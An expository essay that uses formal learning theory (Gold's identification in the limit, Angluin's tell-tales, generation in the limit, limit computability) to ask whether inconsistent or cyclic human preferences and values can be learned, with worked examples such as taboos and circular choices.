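# Can human values be learned in the limit when the target is inconsistent?

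## What is to be learned and what counts as learning it

Value learning is the attempt to infer from evidence what a person, or people in general, care about. The evidence may be choices, answers to questions or statements of principle. Economists have long inferred preferences from purchases. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want, train models on human judgments about which of two outputs is better. The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* describes the most far-reaching version. Its goal is a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes, that captures "what humans care about" well enough for a machine to use it to do better for people than they do for themselves.

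Learning theory is the branch of mathematics that studies when learning from data can succeed. Most of its theorems assume that the data come from a definite target that the learner can represent. Human values fit that assumption badly, because people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, change their answers, and hold principles that conflict. Whether values can be learned also depends on what counts as learning them. A learner could predict a person's choices, or find the utility function that fits those choices best, and still not have a correct account of what the person values.

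### The parts of a learning problem

Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, says that a mathematical model of learning must contain an environment that supplies data, a learner with a stock of hypotheses, and a criterion of success. These can be divided further into five parts. The target is what the learner tries to recover, such as the set of acts a person finds acceptable or her ranking of some holidays. The data are the observations that reach the learner, and the hypothesis class is the set of candidate answers. The learner is a function that takes the observations so far and returns a hypothesis. The standard of success specifies how good the hypothesis must be, and by when.

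The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) illustrates these parts with an ornithologist who examines ravens one at a time. The two hypotheses are that every observed raven is black and that some observed raven is not. A bold learner conjectures that all are black after seeing the first black raven, and changes its answer only if a raven of another colour turns up. A sceptical learner never goes beyond the evidence. If a non-black raven appears, both reach the right answer. If none ever appears, the bold learner has been right since the first bird, while the sceptic never answers the question. Only the bold learner therefore meets the standard of eventually settling on the right answer in either case.

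The ornithologist can be certain that the bold method will eventually reach the right answer, but she can never be certain that it already has, because the next raven might be white. If she had required certainty by a fixed date, the same method would have failed on the same birds.

### Preferences, choices and utility functions

In *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) introduce preferences through an imaginary questionnaire. For every pair of options x and y, a person answers that she prefers x, prefers y, or regards them as equally desirable. The notation x ≽ y means that she finds x at least as desirable as y. If x ≽ y holds but y ≽ x does not, she strictly prefers x, written x ≻ y. If both hold, she is indifferent.

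Such a relation is complete if, for every pair, at least one of x ≽ y and y ≽ x holds. It is transitive if x ≽ y and y ≽ z imply x ≽ z. A rational preference has both properties, so it is a ranking, possibly with ties. Osborne and Rubinstein reserve the term "preference relation" for rational preferences. Philosophers often use "preference" more widely to include cyclic ones, which is more convenient when asking whether a cyclic preference can be learned.

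A utility function u gives each option a number so that x ≽ y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y). When the set of options is finite, every rational preference has such a function, and the proof is a recipe for building it:

1. Find the least desirable options and give them the number 1.
2. Set them aside, find the least desirable of those that remain, and give them the number 2.
3. Continue until no options are left.

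Completeness and transitivity guarantee that each stage has a least desirable option to remove. Options removed at the same stage are equally desirable, and an option removed later is better. Conversely, any preference that can be represented by numbers is complete and transitive, because "at least as large as" is complete and transitive among numbers. *Choice, Preferences and Utility* (Dean, 2015) states the theorem that, on a finite set, a relation has a utility function if and only if it is a rational preference. Only the order of the scores matters, so 1, 2 and 3 represent the same preference as −17, −1 and 5.

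Preferences are attitudes, but an observer usually sees behaviour. A choice function, in Osborne and Rubinstein's definition, gives the option a person picks from every nonempty set of available options. Economists usually assume that she picks the option she most prefers. *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2008) states that a choice function on a finite set fits this assumption exactly when it satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, meaning that if she picks x from a large set, she also picks x from any smaller set that still contains it. An observer can check this condition without knowing anything about her state of mind.

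### A preference that runs in a circle

Suppose a person choosing between three options, two at a time, takes a over b, b over c, and c over a. Dean uses this pattern as an example of choices that no rational preference explains. A utility function would need u(a) > u(b) > u(c) > u(a), which would make u(a) larger than itself. The recipe above fails at its first stage because each option beats one of the others, so none is least desirable. Letting her choose from all three at once does not help, because independence of irrelevant alternatives would require the option she took to win both of its pairs, and each option loses one.

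A person whose preferences form a circle need not be confused, because each preference can have a good reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes someone choosing between three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers box 1 to box 2 for its red ball, box 2 to box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball. In each comparison she finds the balls of the other two colours equally attractive.

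Osborne and Rubinstein get the same result from a person who decides by majority vote among three criteria. The first criterion ranks the options a, b, c, the second ranks them b, c, a, and the third ranks them c, a, b. From each pair, she chooses the option that two of the three criteria favour, so she chooses a over b, b over c, and c over a.

In a noisy version of the example, she makes each of these choices with probability two thirds. This can happen if she consults one of the three criteria at random for each question. The noise makes the cycle hard to see. If her answers are independent, a single round of the three questions gives a cycle, in one direction or the other, with probability (2/3)³ + (1/3)³ = 1/3. In the other two thirds of rounds, her answers look like an ordinary ranking.

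### Five things called inconsistency

The circle is inconsistent in the sense that it breaks an axiom of rational choice. Choices can also break independence of irrelevant alternatives, which says that adding an option should not change someone's preference among the others. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a dinner guest named Erna politely declines the last apple in the fruit basket but would have taken it had there also been an orange. Her behaviour makes sense once the observer describes the options as she does, with "the last piece of fruit" as a different thing from "an apple". Some violations are therefore due more to the observer's hypothesis class than to the person. Others remain under any sensible redescription, and they seem to be common. Most of the roughly 1,300 people who completed Osborne and Rubinstein's long questionnaire about holiday packages broke transitivity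 somewhere.

A second kind of inconsistency occurs when a person gives different answers to the same question. A commuter who slightly prefers the train to the bus may name the train on four mornings and the bus on the fifth, although neither has changed. There may well be a stable ranking behind these answers. The difficulty is in the data, so collecting more can help.

Preferences that change over time pose a different problem, because older data then describe a target that no longer exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a shopper who tires of her favourite mustard, brand A, and comes to prefer brand C. If she used to rank brand B between them, knowing that she now prefers C to A does not settle where B belongs, so a learner needs more information. Economists have disputed how often tastes change. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that stable tastes, together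 with new information about prices and incomes, explain many apparent changes, including fashions and addictions. The encyclopedia entry doubts that this explains every case. It may be impossible to tell from a short record whether a preference has changed. Someone who takes the train on Monday and the bus on Tuesday may have wavered, changed her mind or learned about a strike.

Stated principles can also contradict each other. Suppose a father tells his children never to lie, and also to tell their grandmother that they love every present. If she gives them a jumper they hate, they can't follow both rules. The father's own choices may still be consistent, if he always chooses kindness over honesty. A learner that watches him will then find a ranking of the two values, even though it would reach a contradiction if it took his stated rules as premises.

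The last case is a target that is consistent but non-axiomatizable, meaning that no computable list of axioms generates all of its truths. The truths of arithmetic are the standard example. As an analogy, imagine a grandmother who can always tell whether a division of sweets is fair, while every rulebook her family writes from her verdicts misses some case, however often they extend it. The analogy is rough because no finite run of failed rulebooks could prove that the next one will fail too. Her verdicts may be coherent, but they have no complete written description, so a learner that has to express its hypotheses as lists of rules could never state the whole target.

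### Learnability belongs to classes of targets

Johnson points out that in learning theory, the question of whether one particular person's values are learnable is either undefined or trivial. For any single target, there is a learner that ignores the data and always names that target, so it is right from the start. This works for a target of any complexity, including a cyclic preference, as long as the hypothesis class contains a name for it.

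For any single target, some learner trivially succeeds, such as the constant learner that always outputs that target. But nobody could select that learner without already knowing the answer, so learnability is defined for a class of possible targets. A class is learnable if the same learner succeeds on every target in it without being told in advance which one it faces. This is a substantial requirement, and classes often fail to meet it. E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that no learner can succeed on every target in certain classes.

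Johnson aims to correct writers who took Gold's theorem to be about the complexity of individual languages. The theorem depends instead on how the languages in a class relate to one another. An infinite class in which no two languages share a sentence is easy to learn, however complex each language is, because the first sentence identifies the language. Likewise, the complexity of a value system is not in itself an obstacle to learning it, but even a simple value system can be impossible to learn if the data do not distinguish it from its rivals.

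The circular preference "a over b, b over c, c over a" precisely specifies a complete relation, but one that is not transitive. Ignoring ties, three pairwise questions have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible patterns of answers, of which six are rankings and two are cycles. A learner whose hypothesis class contains all eight can identify the exact relation by asking the three questions, provided the answers are noise-free. If its class contains only the six rankings, it can never identify a cycle, however long it watches. The preference is therefore inconsistent only relative to the class of rankings.

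The drawback of using the larger class is that the learner needs more data. Ten options make 45 pairs, which allow about 35 trillion patterns of strict answers, compared with about 3.6 million rankings. Among rankings, transitivity lets a learner infer many answers from others. When every pattern is possible, no answer carries any information about another pair, so the learner has to ask all 45 questions.

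The philosopher Donald Davidson would have objected to the word "preference" here. He thought transitivity was part of what "prefers" means, as it is part of what "longer than" means, so an interpreter should look for a reading of the person on which her preferences are transitive. Erna's apple shows that this is sometimes good advice. But the circular choices are still there even if we don't call them preferences, and a learner can take their pattern as its target.

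### Three standards of success

The raven problem used the first standard, identification in the limit. The learner must settle permanently on an exactly correct answer after finitely many changes of mind. The standard sets no deadline and requires no signal that learning is over.

Compared with learning in the limit, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning allows some error but gives the learner only a finite number of random examples. With high probability, the learner must return a hypothesis that errs on only a small share of new cases from the same source. The basic form assumes that the target lies in the hypothesis class, which is called the realizable setting.

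The agnostic setting drops that supposition and requires the learner to come close to the best hypothesis in its class. The error floor is the smallest error that any hypothesis in the class makes on the target, and the learner's excess error is its own error minus that floor. The learner succeeds if its excess error is small, even if the floor is high. *Theory of Machine Learning with Limited Data* (2022), which is critical of the approach, describes the aim of statistical learning theory as achieving a loss close to the lowest in the given class, whatever the distribution of the data.

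Whether the circular preference can be learned depends on the standard. Suppose the hypothesis class is the set of rankings, there is no noise, and the three questions come up equally often. Every ranking gets at least one question wrong, so no learner that returns a ranking can be exactly right or have an error below one third. But a learner that returns the ranking (a, b, c), (b, c, a) or (c, a, b) meets the agnostic standard with zero excess error. The best available answer may therefore put any of the three options on top.

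### Preferences as a stand-in for values

Researchers disagree about whether preferences are the right target at all. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences are too thin because they record that one option is better than another but not why. People construct their preferences from reasons, and from concepts such as health or honesty that both describe and evaluate. A learner that has only the comparisons is therefore unlikely to extend them to new situations in ways the person would endorse. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also reject completeness, the assumption that a person faced with any two options either prefers one or finds them equally good. Someone choosing between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a materially secure one without political freedom may find neither option better, yet not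 find them equal. A utility function cannot represent this, because it assigns each option a number, and of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead to align AI systems with norms that suit a system's social role, such as the role of a good assistant, and that the people affected have agreed on.

Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, took up this critique and annotated 94 papers on value alignment. Most of the papers did not define values and relied heavily on preferences instead. This is evidence of a habit in the field, but it does not by itself show that the habit is a mistake. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that utility functions have advantages. A utility function is compact, whereas a bare list of comparisons would be enormous and give little guidance in a new situation.

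In the comments on *What is ambitious value learning?*, its author argues that contradictory behaviour does not rule out a true utility function, because one could in principle rank all possible sequences of actions, take the best, and find a utility function for which that sequence is optimal. This works if such a ranking exists, but a person whose preferences contain a gap or a cycle may not have one. A commenter also objects that "best" assumes a standard that has not been specified.

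Some economists avoid the problem by treating preferences as only a summary of choices. The economists Rubinstein and Salant think this cannot be enough for judging how well someone's life is going. They imagine a person who has a clear notion of what makes her happy but, because of a fault in her "operating system", always picks the option that makes her least happy. Her choices satisfy every axiom of rational choice. An observer could predict all of them and find a utility function that fits them perfectly, but that function would rank her options in the reverse of the order she cares about.

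## Exact learning from an endless stream of examples

E. Mark Gold introduced identification in the limit, the standard that the bold ornithologist met, in a 1967 paper. He wanted a precise model of how somebody could learn to speak a language from hearing it. He treated a language as a set of strings, so his results also apply to other sets, including the set of acts that a person finds acceptable.

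### Gold's model

At each step, the learner receives one piece of information about the target and then guesses what the target is, and the steps continue forever. The abstract of Gold's paper, reprinted in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, describes two kinds of stream. A text lists the target's members in any order, with any repetitions, as long as every member appears at least once. An informant lists all possible items and labels each one as in or out of the target.

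The learner identifies a target from text if it succeeds on every text for that target. It succeeds on a text x₁, x₂, x₃, … if there are a number N and a correct hypothesis h such that its guess on x₁, …, xₙ is h for every n > N. The number N can differ from one text to the next. As with the ravens, no signal marks the final guess. Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles (2007) point out in *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* that in general no procedure can decide whether the learner has reached it.

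Some infinite classes are easy to identify from text. Number the possible acts 0, 1, 2 and so on, and suppose the learner watches a person who eventually performs every act she finds acceptable and never performs any other. If she accepts only finitely many acts, the learner can guess the set of acts it has seen so far. Once she has performed them all, this guess is right and stays the same. Suppose instead that she has exactly one taboo. The learner can guess that her taboo is the lowest-numbered act it has not yet seen. If the taboo is act 7, acts 0 to 6 will all eventually appear and act 7 never will, so the guess will settle on 7. Shafer (2021), in *Language Identification in the Limit*, proves that both of these classes are identifiable. Adding a single set to either class can make it impossible to identify.

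### A stream that defeats every learner

Gold proved that no learner can identify, from text, a class that contains every finite set and at least one infinite set. Call the infinite set A and its members a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on. Given any learner, an opponent who knows how it works can build a text for it to fail on:

1. Show a₁ again and again. An endless run of a₁ is a text for the finite set {a₁}, so a successful learner must at some point guess {a₁}. Stop when it does.
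2. Show a₂ again and again. The stream so far, followed by an endless run of a₂, is a text for {a₁, a₂}, so the learner must at some point guess {a₁, a₂}. Stop when it does.
3. Do the same with a₃, then a₄, and so on through A.

If the learner never makes the required guess at some stage, that stage goes on forever, and the stream is a text for a finite set that the learner fails to identify. If every stage ends, the stream contains exactly the members of A, so it is a text for A. But the learner guesses a different finite set at the end of each stage, so its guess changes infinitely often and never settles on A.

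The opponent is just a way of describing the stream. The proof requires only that such a stream exists for each learner, and it assumes nothing about the learner's memory, computing power or biases. Johnson stresses this against writers who hoped that a sensible bias, such as a preference for simpler hypotheses, would avoid the theorem's conclusion. A learner with that bias is still a function from finite records to guesses, so there is a stream on which it fails. This is also true of a learner that abandons a broad hypothesis when the examples it predicts don't appear.

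The result rules out many familiar classes. Gold found that even the regular languages, the sets of strings that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise, are not identifiable from text.

### Tell-tales

In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which classes are identifiable from text. The difficulty is over-generalisation. A later example will expose the mistake if the learner guesses a set that is too small, but every later example will fit if the guess contains the whole target and more.

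Angluin's condition prevents this by requiring every set in the class to have a tell-tale. A tell-tale for a set L is a finite subset T of L such that no other set in the class both contains T and lies inside L. Once the learner has seen all of T, it can guess L without the risk that the target is a smaller set within L. A class is identifiable from text if and only if it meets this condition. If the learner has to be a computer program, another program must also be able to list the members of each tell-tale.

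The learner in Angluin's proof guesses the first candidate on a list that contains all the examples so far and whose tell-tale has already appeared. Suppose it settled on a wrong candidate. That candidate would contain every example in the text, and therefore the whole target. The target would contain the candidate's tell-tale, because the tell-tale appeared in the text. This would make the target a smaller candidate that contains the tell-tale, which the definition of a tell-tale rules out.

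In Gold's class, the infinite set A has no tell-tale, because any finite subset T of A is itself in the class, contains T, and is a proper subset of A.

Adding a person with no taboos to the class of people with exactly one taboo makes the class impossible to identify from text. Any finite set of acts leaves out some act i, so every act in the set is also acceptable to the person whose only taboo is i. The set of all acts, which is what the new person accepts, therefore has no tell-tale. An opponent can use this to defeat a learner by showing the acts in order while holding one back. When the learner guesses that the missing act is taboo, the opponent shows it and starts holding back a later one. If this continues forever, every act eventually appears, so the sequence is a text for the person without taboos, but the learner keeps guessing new taboos.

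### Allowing more than one guess

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari (2025), in *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit*, study a version of this class that contains the set of all integers and every set missing exactly one integer. They let the learner make several guesses at each step and require only that, from some point on, the guesses always include the correct answer.

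Two guesses are enough here. The learner always keeps "no taboos" as one guess. The other is that the only taboo is the first act on its list that it has not yet seen. The first guess is right from the start if the person has no taboos, and the second eventually settles on the taboo if she has one. The learner still does not find out which guess is correct, although a person could decide between them by saying whether the suspected act is acceptable.

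The general condition for two guesses is a two-level version of Angluin's. Every set L in the class must have a finite subset T such that any smaller set in the class that lies inside L and contains T has an ordinary tell-tale. For k guesses, the condition has k levels. Charikar and colleagues prove that a class meets this condition exactly when it can be split into k classes that are each identifiable with a single guess. In the example, one of these classes contains only the person without taboos, and the other contains everyone with exactly one taboo.

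If people can have up to k taboos, the learner needs k + 1 guesses. If they can have any finite number, no fixed number of guesses is enough. In PAC learning, by contrast, when two classes of yes-or-no rules are each learnable, so is the class that combines them. A learner with several hypotheses can also test them on further data and keep the best.

### Learning from labelled examples

With an informant, over-generalisation is no longer a problem, because a label can show that a hypothesis is too broad. The learner can guess "no taboos" until it receives an act labelled unacceptable, and then guess that this act is the taboo, so it changes its guess at most once.

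Gold's general method is identification by enumeration. The learner puts the hypotheses in a list and always guesses the first one that agrees with all the labels so far. Suppose the target first appears in position z. Each of the z − 1 hypotheses before it is wrong about at least one item, and the informant eventually labels that item. After a finite time the learner has therefore eliminated all of them and reaches the target, which no label contradicts. It changes its guess at most z − 1 times, though it does not know z.

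A computer can carry this out only if the class is uniformly decidable, meaning that a single program can determine whether any given item belongs to any given set on the list. Gold used this method to show that the context-sensitive languages, a much larger class than the regular languages, are learnable from an informant. The same method fails on a text. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) explain in *Language Generation in the Limit* that the learner gets stuck for good if a set that contains the whole target comes before the target on the list.

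The method also requires a countable class of hypotheses, meaning one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. A learner bases each guess on a finite record of examples. If there are countably many possible examples, there are only countably many finite records, so the learner can output only countably many hypotheses. But infinitely many options have uncountably many possible rankings, so no learner can identify all of them, even with perfect labels. Allowing cycles adds more possibilities.

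### Comparisons and cycles

A person who performs only acts she approves of provides something like a text, while someone who answers comparisons provides something closer to an informant. We can treat the second person's preference as a set of ordered pairs, where (x, y) belongs to the set if she finds x at least as desirable as y. If she answers correctly for every pair in both directions, her answers label each possible ordered pair as in the set or not.

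Suppose there are infinitely many holidays of three types: seaside, mountain and city. She prefers any seaside holiday to any mountain holiday, any mountain holiday to any city holiday, and any city holiday to any seaside holiday, and is indifferent between holidays of the same type. A person could prefer either type in each pair or be indifferent, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible preferences. Thirteen are rankings, counting those with ties, and the other 14 are intransitive. A learner that lists all 27 and keeps the first that fits the examples so far will identify her cycle with at most 26 changes of mind. The same limit applies to rankings, because the proof of identification by enumeration doesn't assume transitivity. The learner would fail if it listed only the 13 rankings, as it did with the six rankings of three options.

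Cycles need not prevent learning, even when all the examples are positive. If the learner knows that a person is never indifferent, each report that she prefers x to y also shows that she does not prefer y to x, so the positive examples provide the negative ones too. No such preference relation can be a proper subset of another, so any countable class of them satisfies Angluin's condition, however many cycles it contains.

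Ties are more of a problem. Suppose the learner receives only true reports of the form "x is at least as desirable as y". The person being learned about might be indifferent between all holidays, or might dislike one holiday and be indifferent between the rest. All of these preferences are complete and transitive. But any finite set of reports from the fully indifferent person would also be true of someone whose disliked holiday has not come up yet, which is the problem of the single taboo again. Rational preferences can therefore be impossible to identify from data that would be enough to identify cyclic ones.

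### Finding new acceptable acts without identifying the target

A system that watches approved behaviour may not need to know exactly what a person accepts, as long as it can find something else she would accept. Kleinberg and Mullainathan study this easier task, which they call generation in the limit. At each step the learner sees one more member of the target set and must name a member that has not yet appeared. It succeeds if, after some step, every item it names is new and belongs to the target. Every set that could be the target has to be infinite, because otherwise the learner could run out of new items.

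The taboo example is now easy, even with a single answer at each step. The learner can name any unseen act except the lowest-numbered one. If the person has a taboo, it eventually becomes the lowest-numbered unseen act, and the learner avoids it from then on. If she has none, the learner still avoids one act at each step, but this does no harm.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that one algorithm can do this for every countable class. The idea is to work towards smaller and smaller sets:

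1. After t examples, take the first t candidates on the list and discard any that lack one of the examples.
2. Mark a remaining candidate as critical if every remaining candidate before it on the list contains it.
3. Find the last critical candidate and name one of its members that has not yet appeared.

To see why this works, suppose the target is in position z. If an earlier candidate does not contain the whole target, the stream will eventually show a member that it lacks and so rule it out. There are only finitely many earlier candidates, so after some time all those that remain contain the target, and the target is critical from then on. The last critical candidate is then either the target or a later candidate that lies inside it, so its members are valid, and the learner doesn't need to know z.

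This version of the algorithm has to compare whole sets, but Kleinberg and Mullainathan also give one that only checks whether particular items belong to particular candidates. When the class is finite, they prove that the learner can produce valid new items forever after seeing a certain number of distinct examples, which it can know in advance. No fixed number of examples guarantees identification, even with only two candidates. If the target is either all strings or only the strings of even length, an opponent can keep showing strings of even length for as long as it likes.

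For values, each candidate would be a moral code, meaning a set of acceptable acts. A system that saw only approved acts could eventually propose new acceptable ones without working out which code the person held. Before then, it could make any finite number of mistakes, and under this standard a disastrous mistake counts the same as a trivial one. The guarantee also covers only the system's own proposals, so the system may be unable to judge whether someone else's proposal is acceptable or which of two acceptable acts is better.

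### How much of the target the learner covers

A generator can meet this standard with a narrow range of outputs. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Language Generation Made Simple*, give the example of a generator that has to produce positive whole numbers and only names powers of 10. A household assistant could similarly be right forever by suggesting slightly different ways of making tea. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm is prone to this because it keeps moving to smaller sets to avoid invalid outputs.

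Researchers measure coverage by ordering the target's members, for example by importance, and finding the share of the first n that the learner names before they appear in the stream. The lower density is the limit inferior of this share as n grows, which is roughly the highest level the share eventually stays above. On some targets, the original algorithm has a lower density of zero. In *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration*, Kleinberg and Wei (2025) raised their earlier guarantee on lower density from 1/8 to 1/2 for every countable class.

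No deterministic algorithm can guarantee coverage of more than 1/2, even if it knows the target. At almost every step, an opponent can show the most important item that neither side has named, and so take about half of these items. Cai and colleagues found that a learner that makes random choices can reach 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, if the opponent must fix the stream in advance. They also showed that a learner can achieve the same coverage for several orders of importance at once, which would be useful if people disagreed about which acts matter most.

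Kleinberg and Wei also dropped the assumption that every member of the target eventually appears. This makes the model more realistic for values, since nobody performs every act they would find acceptable. Generation is still possible as long as infinitely many members appear in the stream. If those members have lower density α in the target, the learner's output can have lower density at least α/2. In one of their examples, the target contains every number except one odd number, and the stream contains only even numbers. The learner can never find out which number is missing, but if it keeps naming larger numbers, it will eventually pass the missing one and name only members of the target.

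Coverage of one half can still leave large gaps. Lower density averages over the whole order, so good coverage in one region can make up for poor coverage in another, as *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) points out. An assistant could do well by this measure while proposing almost nothing in a long stretch of the list that deals with medical care. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) considers a stricter measure that requires substantial coverage in every sufficiently large local region. The best possible result then depends on the target. For every number from 0 to 1/2, there is a class containing a target for which that number is the best that any eventually valid generator can achieve.

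### Does Gold's theorem show that values are unlearnable?

Gold's theorem applies only if the learner sees nothing except positive examples, has to succeed on every possible text, and has to get the target exactly right. The class of possible values must also be rich enough that some member has no tell-tale. So the theorem doesn't show that human values are unlearnable just because possible values are extremely varied and we only ever see examples of them.

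People give negative as well as positive evidence about their values when they refuse requests, complain, forbid things or say which of two options they prefer. This evidence still falls short of an informant, because nobody labels every possible act. A system that learned only from records of approved behaviour would be in much the same position as Gold's learner that sees only positive examples. Treating every unseen act as forbidden would not make up for the missing labels, because Gold's theorem also covers learners that do this.

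The requirement to succeed on every text is also unrealistic, because people do not usually arrange their lives to mislead an observer. But assuming random examples instead does not make more classes identifiable. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (Mehrotra, Yu and colleagues, 2026) notes that, without privacy constraints, the same classes are identifiable from random examples as from worst-case streams. By the result of Charikar and colleagues, if a class fails Angluin's condition, then for every learner there is a target and a probability distribution on which a single guess fails to settle correctly with probability at least one half. Randomness does not help because the distribution can be anything, so an act that has not appeared may be acceptable but extremely rare.

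It would help to know how often acceptable acts occur. Shafer gives the example of Alice, who has lunch with Bob every day and notices that he orders pasta or soup but never salad. She reasonably concludes that he is unlikely to order salad tomorrow. In Gold's model, it makes no difference whether Bob has ordered the other dishes once or a million times. But if the examples are independent and the learner knows a minimum probability with which each act would appear if it were acceptable, it can wait to call an act taboo until the act's absence would be very unlikely if it were acceptable. If the learner requires stronger evidence over time, it will, with probability one, make only finitely many mistakes and so identify the class of people with at most one taboo.

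A very good approximation to someone's values might be enough, but whether giving up exactness makes learning easier depends on what counts as close. *Language learnability in the limit for general metrics* (2021) extends the results of Gold and Angluin to learners that only have to come close to the target by some measure of distance. Under one simple measure based on counting, even a class of the kind in Gold's theorem becomes learnable, but the paper dismisses such measures as irrelevant to how people acquire language. Anyone relying on approximation to learn values would similarly have to show that the errors it allowed were unimportant.

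Nobody knows whether the class of possible human values is rich enough for the theorem to apply. There is little reason to think that it contains every finite set, since it is hard to imagine a person who accepts exactly 17 acts and no others. But the taboo example shows that much less is enough to prevent identification. Angluin found that a class is identifiable from text if each item belongs to only finitely many of its sets, but this doesn't help much here, because nearly every value system permits drinking water. A more promising argument is that a human brain has limited capacity and so can perhaps hold only finitely many distinguishable value systems, and every finite class is identifiable from text. In a finite class, a tell-tale for L can be made by taking, for each smaller set in the class that lies inside L, one member of L that the smaller set lacks.

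Even if this argument is right, learning could take far too long, because identification in the limit has no deadline. Children learn their first language within a few years, after about 4.3 million sentences on one estimate. Johnson therefore distinguishes Gold's identifiability from acquirability, which means that almost any normal child, in almost any normal environment, will learn something sufficiently similar to the target by a certain age. Neither implies the other, because a class can fail Gold's test due to streams that no child ever encounters, and a class that passes may still take longer than a lifetime to learn.

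## Values that no list of axioms captures

Identification by enumeration, Gold's method of learning from labelled examples, needs a program that can tell whether any item belongs to any candidate set. Some precisely defined sets have no such program, and some, like the imagined grandmother's verdicts on sharing sweets, have no complete list of axioms. A learner might still reach the right verdict on each question if it could revise its answers.

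### Truths without axioms

A set of truths is non-axiomatizable if no computable list of axioms yields all of it and nothing false. The list can be infinite, but a program must be able to generate it. Otherwise, the complete set of truths would count as its own list of axioms. Kurt Gödel's 1931 work implies that the truths of arithmetic, the true statements about adding and multiplying whole numbers, are non-axiomatizable.

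One proof uses the halting problem, which is to tell whether a given computer program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this for every program. "Program p halts" can be translated into a statement about whole numbers. If arithmetic had a complete list of axioms, a computer could search through the proofs from those axioms until it found one showing that p halts or that it does not. One of the two statements is true, so the search would always end, and the computer would solve the halting problem.

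A value could have the same structure. A judge might, for example, find a legal procedure acceptable if it eventually reaches a decision and unacceptable if it goes on forever. If procedures can be complicated enough to imitate any computer program, deciding which ones meet her standard amounts to solving the halting problem. A program could list the procedures that meet it by running them all side by side and reporting each one that finishes, but no program could list the ones that fail. No list of axioms therefore yields all the correct verdicts. The example is artificial, but her standard is simple and consistent.

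### Answers that can change

Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, asked what a machine could decide if it could revise its answers. Given a question, the machine prints a series of yeses and noes. It can change its answer any finite number of times and its last answer must be correct, but nothing marks that answer as the last. Gold (1965), in *Limiting recursion*, published in the same journal issue, described the idea as an endless sequence of guesses that after some point are all the same and correct.

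A procedure of this kind settles the halting problem one program at a time. The machine first answers "does not halt" and then runs the program. If the program stops, the machine changes its answer to "halts". If the program runs forever, the first answer was right. The answer therefore changes at most once. The same machine can give the judge's verdicts by labeling each procedure "unacceptable" until that procedure reaches a decision. It can never indicate that a verdict of "unacceptable" is final.

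A set S is limit computable if some computable function f(x, t) settles, as t grows, on 1 for every x in S and on 0 for every other x. Trial-and-error procedures decide exactly these sets. Putnam proved that these are also exactly the sets a computer could decide outright if it could look up the answer to any halting question.

Some questions require a machine to change its answer more than once. To find out whether a program halts on exactly one input, a machine can start with "no", switch to "yes" when the program halts on some input, and switch back if it halts on another. Putnam showed that a fixed maximum number of changes is enough only for questions built with "and", "or" and "not" from questions like the halting problem, where a machine can always confirm a "yes" eventually. For other questions, the number of changes depends on the case. Van der Mude (2013), in *Computing in the Limit*,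 gives the example of finding the smallest program that prints a given number. A machine can run all programs side by side and name the smallest one that has printed the number so far. Each new answer is a smaller program, so the changes eventually stop.

### Why arithmetic is out of reach

No trial-and-error procedure can settle, for every program, whether the program halts on every input. For any procedure M that makes a sequence of guesses about this question, a programmer can write a program q that runs M on q's own code. Given the input n, q goes through M's guesses about q from the nth onwards and halts at the first "no".

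If M settles on "no", then q finds a "no" and halts on every input n, so M is wrong. If M settles on "yes", then q runs forever on any input beyond the position of M's last "no", so M is wrong again. If M never settles, it also fails.

The statement that q halts on every input also translates into arithmetic, so a procedure that settled all of arithmetic would settle this question too. The truths of arithmetic are therefore not limit computable. A more general proof starts from Putnam's observation that every limit computable set can be defined in the language of arithmetic. Alfred Tarski showed in the 1930s that the set of arithmetical truths cannot be, because such a definition would allow someone to write a sentence that amounts to "this sentence is not true".

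Taking limits repeatedly helps with particular questions. Each guess about q could itself be the limit of another sequence of guesses. Criscuolo, Minicozzi and Trautteur proved in *Limiting Recursion and the Arithmetic Hierarchy* (1975) that finitely many such limits are enough for any function definable in arithmetic. But harder questions need more limits, and no fixed number of limits is enough for all of arithmetic.

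Neither the judge's verdicts nor the truths of arithmetic can be axiomatized, but a machine can reach each of the judge's verdicts in the limit. A lack of axioms therefore does not by itself rule out learning in the limit.

### Computing a target and learning which target it is

The machine that works out the judge's verdicts has her standard from the start, so it needs time but no data, and it learns nothing about her. Van der Mude points out that this is "not an identification problem". A value learner, by contrast, has to find out from evidence which standard a person holds.

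A learner can identify a person's standard and still be unable to predict what she will accept. Suppose it knows that she accepts either exactly the true statements of arithmetic or exactly the false ones. If she accepts "1 + 1 = 2", the learner knows that she accepts the true ones. It still has no general method for determining, even in the limit, whether she would accept a new statement.

Identification can also be possible in principle but impossible for a computer. In *On the Turing complexity of learning finite families of algebraic structures*, Bazhenov and San Mauro (2021) constructed two infinite structures. Some learner, shown larger and larger finite parts of one of them, can identify in the limit which structure it is seeing, but no computer program can. A program that could look up answers to the halting problem would succeed. They also cite a similar result by Martin Kummer and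 Frank Stephan about sets whose members some program can list, such as the set of procedures that meet the judge's standard. A learner can identify all such sets from labelled examples only if it can solve the halting problem.

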